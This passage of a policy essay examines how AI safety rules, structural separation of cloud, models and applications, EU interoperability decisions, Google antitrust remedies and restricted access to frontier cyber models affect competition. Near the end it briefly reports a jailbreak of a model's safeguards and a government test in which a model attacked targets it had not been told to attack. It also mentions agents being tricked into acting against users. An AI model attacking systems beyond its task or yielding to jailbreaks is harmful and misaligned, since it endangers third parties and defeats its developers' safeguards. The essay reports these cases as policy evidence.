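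Delay can also hurt newcomers more than established developers, which keep selling their older models during the 30-day review in the US government's voluntary framework. A start-up with only one model has nothing to sell in that time. If it spends $20 million a month and has $240 million in the bank, the wait uses up a twelfth of its money. Staff would also have limited access to the model during the review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so they could not easily spend the month improving it.

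A different kind of waiting period could help newcomers. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. This wait would mostly slow the leaders and give followers time to catch up.

Legal uncertainty makes it harder to raise money. In the EU, a developer may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training a model it expects to cross the computing threshold, according to the law firm Steptoe. The developer can object, but the Commission decides, and by then investors may already have paid for the training run. The American framework is vaguer. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present national security risks, but Axios' sources said it does not clearly define either term. Officials share the classified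 threshold with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Officials with wide discretion can favour a company without meaning to. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 and pressed OpenAI to limit its next one, then lifted both sets of restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. A start-up without lawyers and lobbyists in Washington would probably have waited longer.

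The White House says it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, argues that companies cannot realistically refuse once officials see a national security risk (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

### When newcomers face less scrutiny

Safety pressure can also make entry easier if it falls mainly on the incumbent. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) analyzes a market in which an incumbent and a newcomer each train a model on a set of examples. For each example, a company chooses to teach its model either the most useful answer or the safest one. Too many unsafe answers would damage the company's reputation. The incumbent has to meet a stricter safety standard because regulators and the public watch it more closely.

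The incumbent therefore spends some of its data on safety, which makes its model less useful. Call the share of data it spends on safety s, and let L measure how far the useful answers differ from the safe ones. Even with unlimited data, the incumbent's performance error cannot fall below s²L. A newcomer that faces no safety standard can spend all its data on performance. Its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.34), where N is the amount of data and 0.34 is an estimate from real language models. Leaving out constant factors, the newcomer matches the incumbent when

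N = (s²L)^(−1/0.34).

So a newcomer with limited data can catch up with an incumbent that has unlimited data. If closer scrutiny makes the incumbent raise s from 10 to 20 per cent, the incumbent's minimum error quadruples, and the newcomer needs only about 1/59 as much data to catch up.

The advantage is smaller when the incumbent's data are limited too. If the incumbent has little data, the newcomer needs about the same amount. In a middle range, the newcomer's requirement grows with the incumbent's data to the power of about 0.75, so when the incumbent's data grow tenfold, the newcomer needs only 5.6 times as much. Beyond that range, the newcomer's requirement stops growing.

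The newcomer in the model is less safe than the incumbent. The incumbent's safety error is (1 − s)²L, or 0.64L when it uses 20 per cent of its data for safety. The newcomer's is L, which is 56 per cent higher. All the users in the model choose whichever product performs best, so they would all move to the less safe one. Tightening the rules for the incumbent alone could therefore make the products people use more dangerous. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of entry leads to a race to the bottom for safety.

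Giving the newcomer a standard closer to the incumbent's would limit the damage but would also make entry much harder. If the gap between the best performance each standard allows is halved, a newcomer needs about 8 to 15 times as much data to compete with an incumbent that has unlimited data, and possibly more when the gap is already small.

These figures come from linear regression, a far simpler method than the ones behind a chatbot, and nobody has checked them against real companies. The model leaves out the cost of computing power and what happens after the newcomer enters the market. A successful newcomer would attract scrutiny too, so its advantage might be temporary. Jagadeesan and colleagues' mechanism works only where safety makes a product less useful, so it would do little for a newcomer selling to banks that want fewer errors.

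### Who helps to write the rules

The American Conservative argues that Amodei's proposals would "strangle new companies in the cradle", because only wealthy, established companies could meet them. The timing adds to such suspicions, since the large American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial lead (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*).

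OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the federal framework, The Next Web reported, and Nvidia staff joined the meetings about it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). 高 counted more than ten companies at the White House on 4 August, while a source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). Companies that officials didn't invite had not seen the rules, so they could not comment on them.

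The director of the National Security Agency is responsible for setting the threshold, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), and reviewing a draft falls well short of that role. None of these accounts shows that a company chose the threshold or persuaded officials to change it.

The framework also appears to leave out open models and many less advanced systems, which is an odd result for companies trying to burden their competitors. Nolan reports that this could help companies trying to catch up. But some developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies on the unpublished list of "trusted partners" could also gain an advantage, because early access to new models would let them start building products or fixing their software before their competitors.

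California's auditing laws give less support to the charge. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 makes AI auditors register with the state and bars them from auditing a company if a financial interest could impair their objectivity. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that neither law requires a developer to buy an audit, though having an audit can reduce the developer's liability for harm. A large developer's support for these laws is therefore weak evidence that it wants to keep others out.

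The audits could still become a barrier if insurers or business customers insisted on them. Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*.

OpenAI has been open about wanting to influence state law. Its chief lobbyist, Lehane, reportedly wants California, New York and Illinois to pass similar safety laws, and then wants Congress to adopt the shared standard nationally. Google favours an independent body, with industry support and federal oversight, to verify voluntary audits. Open-model companies lobby too. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early restrictions on models, arguing that restrictions would let a few large companies with closed models monopolise the market. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells chips to anyone who runs an open model.

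### The companies' reply

Amodei answers that voluntary promises are not enough, because a single company that abandons its commitments could endanger the public. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that in his essay of 30 November he warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Under his proposals, InfoCom reports, companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed every rule, and states could set stricter rules than Congress. A company would be unlikely to ask for either provision if it only wanted protection.

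Lehane defends national rules on different grounds, saying that a patchwork of state laws takes up resources that companies could use for safety research. This argument is stronger for small companies, which have fewer lawyers to keep track of each state's rules.

These replies show that the rules would cost the large developers something, but a costly rule can still be profitable for them. Suppose a rule costs a developer with $50 billion in revenue $10 million a year and keeps out a newcomer that would have taken 1 per cent of its sales. The developer keeps $500 million in sales, or $50 million in profit at a 10 per cent margin. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has made that calculation, so it is more useful to ask whether the rule would reduce a serious danger and whether a cheaper rule would reduce it as much.

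### Rules that cost newcomers less

A computing threshold spares small developers almost entirely, but it can miss dangerous models that take little computing to train, such as distilled models or those specialised in biology. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would catch more of these, but models would have to be tested to see whether they meet it, so developers of harmless models would bear some of the cost. A short public screening test could keep that cost down.

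Revenue floors spare the smallest companies the fixed cost, which burdens them most. Under California's $500 million floor, the $10 million cost in the example would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the floor, while companies below it would pay nothing. This jump in cost could discourage a company from growing past $500 million, though a legislature could phase the duties in. The larger drawback is to safety, because a revenue floor creates the unequal scrutiny in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, with the same risk that customers move to a less careful newcomer.

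Publicly funded testing saves a start-up from paying for its own tests, but the public laboratory needs enough money and staff. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has $15 million a year and would need $84 million to carry out Trump's AI action plan, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would collect $50 million from a company with $50 billion in revenue and $500,000 from one with $500 million. Two companies of the larger size could cover the $69 million shortfall.

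Hiring may be harder than raising the money, since fewer than 1 per cent of people with doctorates in AI go into government. An understaffed laboratory would have a queue, which would bring back the delay that hurts start-ups. Licensed private testers could shorten the queue, but they would charge fees.

Competition authorities could also have a formal role in writing safety standards. Before a standard took effect, the authority might have to publish an opinion on which developers could not afford to meet it and whether a cheaper test would find the same dangers. Ramzanali and Lenhart go further and propose a new federal agency that would enforce safety testing, encourage competition and protect data. They argue that rules for a few frontier companies cannot fix the neighbouring markets those companies depend on, such as cloud computing and search.

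Giving competition officials a formal role would take time, and they might weaken an expensive but worthwhile test. But a single agency would settle conflicts between safety and competition internally, where outsiders might never hear about them, while two agencies would disagree in public. The competition authority should probably have a right to be heard on safety standards, but not to veto them.

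The designs differ most in how they treat a harmless newcomer and a small developer with a dangerous model:

| Design | Harmless newcomer | Small but dangerous developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | Pays nothing below it | Escapes if training was cheap |
| **Capability threshold** | Pays for screening | Covered if the test includes its danger |
| **Revenue floor** | Pays nothing until sales grow | Escapes |
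| **Publicly funded testing** | Pays in time and staff | Covered only if the test is mandatory |
| **Role for competition authorities** | May get a cheaper rule | Depends on the rule |

Lawmakers could combine these designs by basing reporting requirements on a developer's revenue and testing requirements on how dangerous its model could be. A 20-person company with a model that could help design a pathogen would then be exempt from annual reports but would still have to pass a free test at a public laboratory. Some barriers would remain, because the developer would have to pay to fix any dangerous ability the laboratory found and to guard the model against theft. If a start-up cannot afford to secure such a model, the rule should keep it out of the market, even though that would mean one fewer competitor.

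## Structural separation of computing, models and applications

Structural separation might strengthen competition without changing the number of developers, whereas safety rules can reduce that number as a side effect. Structural separation bars one company from owning two linked businesses, such as cloud computing and model development. For example, the Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying goods, with one exception, from any company in which they held a stake. The aim was for railways to serve all shippers equally and not favour their own businesses.

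Breaking up a firm within one market, by contrast, reduces concentration in that market. If a developer with 40 per cent of the market for models had to split into two competing developers with 20 per cent each, there would be one more developer and the index of concentration would fall by 40² − (2 × 20²) = 800 points. If it had to sell its data centres instead, it would still have 40 per cent of the market and the index would not change. Someone who wants few frontier developers therefore has an obvious objection to the first remedy but not to the second.

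### Three places to cut

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the fullest case for separation in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a joke is using an application. That application uses the model GPT-4, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

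They put the most emphasis on separating the cloud from the models and applications above it. Cloud companies would sell computing power to all kinds of customers, much as utilities sell electricity, and could not favour their own models. If regulators decided that chips and cloud computing work better under one owner, they could leave those together and separate both from models.

Separating models from applications would let OpenAI rent out its models but not sell ChatGPT. Start-ups that build on those models would no longer compete with their own supplier. But frontier developers would lose the subscriptions that help pay for their research, and safety might suffer. In Tsoy's model, a provider that only rents out its AI gets just part of the benefit of its safety work. A developer with its own chatbot keeps the whole benefit on that product and can see directly how people misuse it. Narechania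 and Sitaraman suggest a lighter rule that would fit here, requiring developers to offer their models to all application makers on equal terms.

Their proposal does not include the third possible separation, between safety evaluation and development. A developer needs its own testers during training, when it can still fix the problems they find, so the rule could sensibly cover only the final evaluation before release. Under it, the evaluator could not own shares in a developer or sell it other services. California's conflict-of-interest rule for AI auditors imposes part of this separation. Separate ownership would still do little to make the evaluator independent if most of its income came from one developer.

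### Equal treatment and a public cloud

A cloud company with no models of its own can still refuse customers or charge some of them prices they can't afford. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore add non-discrimination duties, which would require a cloud company to serve every customer, publish its prices and charge everyone the same. Regulators could also impose these duties without separation, but Narechania and Sitaraman think that might be second best. Officials would have to compare how the company treats its own businesses with how it treats everyone else's, or wait for complaints from customers who are afraid of upsetting their supplier. It is much easier to check whether a company owns a prohibited business.

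They also propose a public option, a publicly provided cloud alongside the private ones. They expect it to increase competition only marginally, though it could give researchers computing power they can afford. When they wrote, Japan was building a supercomputer for AI companies. The American plan for a National AI Research Resource was vaguer, and they warn that it could become a government contract with the same few cloud companies. They also suggest a research cloud that universities, non-profits and the government would own jointly.

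### Whether separation serves both goals

The safety argument for separation comes from AI Impacts, which prefers a supply chain in which no company controls most of the steps. Narechania and Sitaraman argue for separation without aiming to slow AI down. Together, the two arguments suggest a compromise in which separation would stop cloud companies from favouring their own models and create independent suppliers that could refuse a reckless customer, while leaving the number of frontier developers unchanged.

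The argument about favouritism is the most convincing. Suppose a cloud company would earn $10 million by renting chips to a rival developer, but the rival's improved model would then reduce the profit from the cloud company's own model by $15 million. The company would do better to refuse, but if it had no model of its own, it would rent out the chips. Owning shares in a developer can create the same incentive, which is why the railway rule covered stakes as well as outright ownership. A similar rule for AI would make Amazon choose between owning part of Anthropic and selling it computing power.

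The split would not immediately change the number of developers, but that number might soon grow if newcomers found it easier to enter once they no longer had to rent chips from a competitor. Competition authorities would welcome the new entrants, but people who want few developers would not.

The argument about refusing customers is the weakest. AI Impacts imagines five companies without competitors, one each for making chips, maintaining operating systems, collecting data, training base models and fine-tuning them. Any of them could slow the others, though probably not stop them, so only one of the five has to be cautious. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing to help a reckless project, the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

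But three companies dominate cloud computing. If one turned a developer away, the developer could go to the other two, so the check would work only if all three refused. On the same assumptions, the chance of that is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. They would be more likely to refuse together if they had all seen the same evidence of danger, but an agreement to do so could be an illegal boycott. The check works best where a supplier has no competitors, as in lithography, and every new cloud company would weaken it.

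Narechania and Sitaraman's proposed duty to serve all customers would further weaken suppliers' ability to check developers, because a supplier that must serve everyone cannot turn away a careless developer. Lawmakers could make an exception for developers that a safety authority had found in breach of its rules. The authority would then check developers, and it could order all three cloud companies to stop serving one at once. That is probably better than relying on suppliers to refuse careless developers voluntarily.

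### Money, security and the pressure to race

A cloud company also loses money by refusing a customer. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16 billion a year through 2033. If a fifth of that were profit, cutting Anthropic off would cost Google more than $3 billion a year. Suppose a disaster would cost Google $100 billion. Refusing Anthropic would pay only if it lowered the annual chance of disaster by more than three percentage points.

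A supplier with a competing model may have more reason to raise an alarm about a rival's, as Amazon did about Anthropic's Fable 5. A supplier with no model of its own would have been easier to believe, but it might have had less reason to look for the fault or report it.

Frontier developers also depend on their suppliers for capital. A strict ban on suppliers owning stakes in developers would have ruled out nearly three quarters of the investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026. Anthropic's stock-market listing shows that a leading developer can raise as much elsewhere, but Amazon and Google had already paid for much of Anthropic's growth. A ban would hurt newcomers most, so a better rule might let cloud companies invest in young developers and require them to sell their stakes once the developer lists its shares.

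Separation can also create security problems. Judge Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) on remedies in the Google search case found that the Chrome browser relied on Google's systems and engineers for sign-in, data storage and cybersecurity. One witness feared that an independent Chrome would be less secure. A separated AI laboratory would similarly have to keep its weights on another company's machines, and staff at both companies would have to guard them. Anthropic already rents its computing power from others, so the arrangement is workable. The risk would probably be greatest during the move, while engineers were copying data and changing who could access it.

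A laboratory that loses a rich parent company may also race harder. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, developers take less care when coming second is worse for them. Coming second is worse for a laboratory that would run out of money than for one whose parent can keep funding it. The effect depends on how the company is split, because a laboratory that loses only its data centres may still have a rich parent.

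### Google without its cloud and chips

Suppose Alphabet, Google's parent, had to spin off its cloud and chip business but could keep its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its advertising business. Advertising brought in about 73 per cent of Alphabet's revenue last year, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. That income could sustain DeepMind for a while even if a competitor was ahead.

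Alphabet would also have to decide what to do with Google's shares in Anthropic. The new cloud company could take them, or Alphabet could sell them. Alphabet could instead keep the cloud business and sell only the shares. The table compares these choices, counting only the American frontier developers and Google's dealings with Anthropic and DeepMind.

| | Today | Split, cloud company takes the shares | Split, shares sold | Shares sold, no split |
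|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developers** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Developers that the cloud business could refuse as an outside supplier** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Conflict: supplier competes with its customer** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Conflict: supplier owns part of its customer** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Conflict: developer owns part of a competitor** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Conflict: supplier loses sales by refusing a customer** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
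| **Total conflicts** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The full split gives DeepMind an outside supplier for the first time, but that supplier then depends on a second large customer. Selling the shares alone removes as many conflicts as combining the sale with the split, and is far less disruptive. But Google would still be renting chips to a competitor, the conflict that worries competition authorities most.

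### Two refusals to break up Google

American courts are reluctant to order structural separation. In the search case, the government wanted Google to sell Chrome, and also its Android operating system if competition had not recovered after five years. Judge Mehta refused both requests in September 2025.

The judge in the Google search case applied a test from the 2001 *Microsoft* case, which requires the government to show a significant causal connection between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before a court breaks up a company. Google's exclusive contracts had helped preserve its monopoly, but so had the quality of its search engine and years of investment. The government had not shown that milder remedies would fail without a sale of Chrome. Over 80 per cent of Chrome's users were outside the United States, although the case concerned only the American market. The benefit also looked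 small, since the government's economist expected the sale to move about 7 per cent of the market to Google's rivals. The government offered no evidence that a sale of Android was feasible.

Mehta also rejected a ban on Google favouring its own products because he saw no legal or factual basis for one. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did order Google to share some search data with competitors.

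Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar decision on 2 September 2026 in the Google advertising technology case. She had already found that Google illegally tied AdX, its exchange for online advertisements, to the software that publishers use to manage their advertising space. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, but Brinkema declined to order a sale. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, she applied the same causal test and found that lawful factors had contributed substantially to Google's position. She accepted that the question was "arguably closer" than in the search case, because Google had illegally acquired its advertising technology monopolies as well as illegally maintaining them.

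Her practical objections are the most relevant to AI. AdX depends on Google infrastructure with more than 100 million lines of code, and the government had not identified a viable buyer. Moves of a similar size had taken five to eight years, whereas Google could implement the alternative remedies within 15 months. These include ending the tie and letting rival advertising software receive bids from AdX in real time, with a monitor to check compliance.

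In a brief before the ruling, the Department of Justice argued that such rules would make Google act against its own economic interests and leave the court supervising the market. Brinkema answered that a lack of trust alone could not justify a sale, according to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that Brinkema gave too little weight to evidence that Google had replaced each abandoned tactic with a new one. Montoya also considers it unfair to blame the government for having no buyer, because interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. That complaint is reasonable, and it would apply equally to the lack of a buyer for Google's data centres.

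Montoya adds that Brinkema saw AI as a possible threat to the display advertising market and counted this against a sale. Mehta had also treated AI as a possible challenger to Google. The growth of AI has therefore made judges less willing to break up Google, which is itself a leading AI developer.

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US authorities have now lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, and that trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. The two Google rulings could change on appeal. Both sides have appealed in the search case and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Koenig's (2026) *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has said it will appeal in the advertising case, where the parties were still working on the final judgment in mid-November, according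 to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

A case to separate Google's cloud business from DeepMind would face all these obstacles, and the government would first have to prove that Google had broken the law. The FTC's 2025 report on cloud partnerships accused no company of doing so. Forcing Google to sell its Anthropic shares might be easier. Mehta distinguished Chrome, which Google built itself, from the large block of General Motors shares that the chemical company du Pont had bought. In the du Pont case, the Supreme Court called complete divestiture "peculiarly appropriate" for share purchases that violate the Clayton Act. The government would still have to show that Google's investment was such a purchase.

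Congress could separate the businesses by statute, as it did with the railways, without having to prove a violation. The engineering would be no easier, however, and if the split took five to eight years, as Brinkema's comparisons suggest, it could come too late to affect the race it was meant to slow. Congress could act faster by starting with new investments and new data centres, where there would be nothing to separate yet.

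## Interoperability rules and limits on access to powerful models

A government that cannot break up a company can still order it to open part of its business to competitors. How safe the order is depends mostly on which part the company has to open.

### Five things a company can open

The table lists five things a company might open, roughly in order of the risk involved.

| What the company opens | Example | Main danger | Can the company take it back? |
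|---|---|---|---|
| **User data and memory** | Moving a chatbot's record of past conversations to a competitor | Theft of private information | Not once someone has copied it |
| **Connections between agents and tools** | An assistant that sends email through another company's app | A criminal tricks the agent into acting against its user | Yes |
| **A platform's distribution** | A rival chatbot inside a messaging app | Scams reach more people | Yes |
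| **Query access to a model** | Renting a model over the internet | Help with cyberattacks or weapons, and distillation | Yes, but not the answers already given |
| **Model weights** | A model that anyone can download | The same misuse, with nobody watching | No |

The first three mostly endanger the product's users, who can weigh the risk for themselves. The last two can endanger other people, so the developer and its customers have too little reason to be careful. Someone could therefore support letting people move a chatbot's memory to a competitor, which would make them less dependent on the personal agents that worry von Thun, and still oppose releasing a frontier model's weights.

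The order is only rough. An agent that can act inside a banking app could do its user more harm than a chatbot that can only exchange messages. European rules already treat acting inside apps more cautiously than distribution.

### Android and search data under the Digital Markets Act

In 2023, the European Commission designated Android, Google Search and other Google services under the Digital Markets Act, but none of them is a chatbot. The Act therefore affects AI mainly through products that AI companies need to reach users or find information. On 16 July 2026, the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced two binding decisions about those products.

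The first requires Google to give competing AI services the same access to 11 Android features as its own assistant, Gemini. Access must be free and cover other manufacturers' Android devices. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, users will be able to summon a rival assistant by voice, let it read the screen and have it order a meal through a delivery app. Rivals will also get equal access to small models already installed on the phone, such as Gemini Nano. This is a kind of query access, but these models are far below the frontier.

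The Act lets Google take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them. For five of the 11 features, Google may also require assistants to meet set standards of privacy, security and integrity. An assistant needs these five features to automate tasks on the screen, act inside apps, change system settings, search data that apps store on the phone, and make suggestions based on what the user is doing. Google and independent third parties will certify assistants within four weeks of an application, and Google may not add commercial conditions.

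Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that a rival assistant needs almost exactly these five features to compete. The independent certifiers only partly answer this objection, because Google approves them and appoints the body that hears appeals. Some conditions are also vague, such as the requirement to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google can suspend even a certified assistant if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause immediate harm to users.

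In its earlier Apple decision, the Commission said a platform could not exclude competitors merely because it distrusted them, since outsiders cannot verify trust. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission probably changed its approach because it considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. Greater risk is a good reason to screen assistants, but a weaker reason to give their main competitor so much control over the screening. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, called the Commission's April draft "substantive and well-targeted", but it appeared before the Commission announced the certification scheme.

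Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and make most of the changes to Android by 1 August 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Even a binding duty can take a long time to produce results. Mayer Brown reports that 56 formal interoperability requests to one mobile platform had not led to a working solution.

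The second decision requires Google to share the search data it collects to improve its own search engine, including what people ask and which results they click. Providers of chatbots with a search function qualify to receive it. Google must anonymise the data, and before sharing it may assess whether a recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data-protection risks.

According to BTW Media, recipients may not use the data for anything except building or improving a search service, and Google can keep its algorithms to itself. A developer could therefore use the data to help its chatbot find better web pages, but probably not to train its next general model, so the effect on competition to build frontier models should be small. Google had until November 2026 to finalise the dataset and must start sharing it in January 2027, though the courts can still review both decisions.

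### AI assistants on WhatsApp

The Commission's case against Meta relies on Article 102, the older ban on abuse of dominance, rather than the Digital Markets Act. AI companies used to offer their assistants on WhatsApp through its interface for businesses such as travel agents. In October 2025, Meta announced a ban on every general-purpose assistant except its own. In March 2026, it readmitted competitors but charged a fee that the Commission considered equivalent to the ban.

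On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Because the order was interim, the Commission had to show only that Meta's conduct appeared at first sight to break the law, and that waiting for a final decision risked serious and irreparable harm to competition. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said the Commission had last used this power in 2019 and would use it again in similar circumstances.

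The Commission announced no security exception like the one for Android. But because the order restores the old terms, Meta can presumably still enforce any rules against spam and fraud that those terms contained. Meta argued that technical pressures justified excluding its competitors. The Commission rejected that argument in its full decision, which it published on 20 October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

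The rejection seems reasonable, because Meta had run the same arrangement until January and the assistants could already talk to people through their own apps. Meta's other complaint, quoted in The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026), is that OpenAI and other very large companies will get for free a product that European businesses pay for.

Meta said it would appeal. The Commission's main investigation continues, and the order will last until that investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

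### Google's search data in the United States

Judge Mehta's final judgment in the American search case took effect more slowly. It dates from 5 December 2025 and imposes remedies for six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. Google must give qualified competitors part of its search index, some data on how people use its results, and some search results to show their own users. The security exception is part of the qualification test, which covers data security and national security.

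Google asked Mehta to suspend these duties during its appeal. It argued that it could never undo the disclosure, and that people have an interest in what happens to their search queries (MediaPost, *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). Public Knowledge (2026) filed a brief stressing that the remedies are important for competition in search and AI. In May, Mehta refused to suspend the duties because the risk of immediate harm was low and any sharing was unlikely to happen soon (Hoodline, *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing*, 2026). Google may ask again once a competitor is ready to receive the data (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026).

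Google is right that nobody can recall search data once others have copied it, and the same is true of model weights. But search records do not help anyone build a weapon. A leak of search data would mostly harm Google and the people whose searches became public, which is serious but much more limited than the harm a weapon could do.

At a hearing on 30 October, Mehta expressed concern that preparations were still dragging on (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). The government had filed its main appeal brief on 21 October, before the appeals court had scheduled a hearing (U.S. Department of Justice, *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States*, 2026).

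### Keeping a powerful model for a few partners

None of these duties requires a company to sell access to a frontier model or publish its weights. A developer can therefore limit its best model to a few chosen customers and cite safety as the reason, which may be true even if the restriction also helps its business.

In spring 2026, Anthropic said that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found thousands of security flaws in a single day, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 companies, on condition that they use it only to find and fix flaws in important software. The companies in this scheme, Project Glasswing, include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the security firm CrowdStrike.

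Limiting access to a model that finds security flaws gives defenders a head start, which they need because the model is just as useful to attackers. Keeping the group small also reduces the risk of a leak. If each company had an independent 0.5 per cent chance per year of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 18 per cent with 40 companies and 87 per cent with 400.

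That calculation supports giving only a few companies access, but it doesn't establish which ones. In ProMarket, Madhavi Singh objects that Google could secure its browser while smaller competitors had no chance to secure theirs, which might leave their products more exposed than Google's when Anthropic released the model. CrowdStrike would gain a similar advantage over smaller security firms. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not partners, and it was unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies counted as critical. Singh also thinks the partners' arrangement could be an illegal agreement to exclude outsiders.

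Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, which makes it harder for Anthropic to defend a list that it drew up without published criteria. The investments do not prove favouritism, because all four would belong on almost any list of companies whose software matters.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it said in September was its first model to reach the "critical" cyber level in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI said it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

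### A four-part test for safety limits

European competition law allows a dominant company to exclude others if it has a legitimate reason and goes no further than necessary. This defence is called objective justification. Courts have been wary of accepting safety as a legitimate reason. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns argued that competitors' nails were dangerous to use in its tools. The court answered that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative against products it considers unsafe when public authorities exist to deal with them.

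A developer that withholds its own product has a better argument than Hilti, which was trying to keep out other companies' products. It may also never need the defence, because although OpenAI might be dominant in chatbots, it would be harder to show that either company dominates a market for finding security flaws.

Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* adds that refusing to grant access in the first place is generally an abuse only if competitors cannot do without it. The threshold can be lower when a company withdraws access it has already given, as Meta did. This could create a bad incentive in AI, because a developer that restricted a model after discovering a danger might face a stronger claim than one that had never released it. Objective justification should protect the developer that restricted its model if its evidence is good.

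Regulators could use the same idea without a court case, by asking four questions about any limit on access:

1. Has the developer documented the danger?
2. Has it published its criteria for access, and do they treat competitors and partners alike?
3. Is the limit no wider, and will it last no longer, than the danger requires?
4. Does someone outside the company review it?

Neither programme clearly passes all four parts, though OpenAI's does better.

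| | Project Glasswing | Astra's cyber limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Documented danger** | Mostly | Yes |
| **Published, neutral criteria** | No, on Singh's account | Unclear |
| **No wider than needed** | Doubtful | Probably, if the safeguards hold |
| **Outside review** | No government oversight at the start | Of the danger, but not clearly of who gets access |

The outside evidence of danger is stronger for Astra than for Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Astra in simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed a software supply-chain attack on targets it had not been told to attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported. The claims about Mythos came from Anthropic, but its partners could check each flaw as they fixed it. Singh recalls that OpenAI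 once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous and that the large-scale harm it feared never came. That false alarm is a reason to ask for evidence, but it is a poor guide to the dangers of a much more capable model.

Anthropic could improve Glasswing's criteria without letting everyone in. For example, it could accept applications from any company whose software runs on more than ten million devices and that meets a published security standard. If too many companies qualified, an independent body could choose among them. OpenAI should publish similar conditions for Daybreak, because calling the recipients "a small group of testers" does not explain why it chose them.

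OpenAI's limit is narrower because OpenAI withholds one set of abilities and still sells the rest, while Anthropic withheld a whole model, Mythos. But OpenAI's limit works only as long as the model refuses requests for the withheld abilities, and the jailbreak Amazon reported in Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how such safeguards can fail. If Anthropic could not yet trust its safeguards, it may have needed to withhold all of Mythos.

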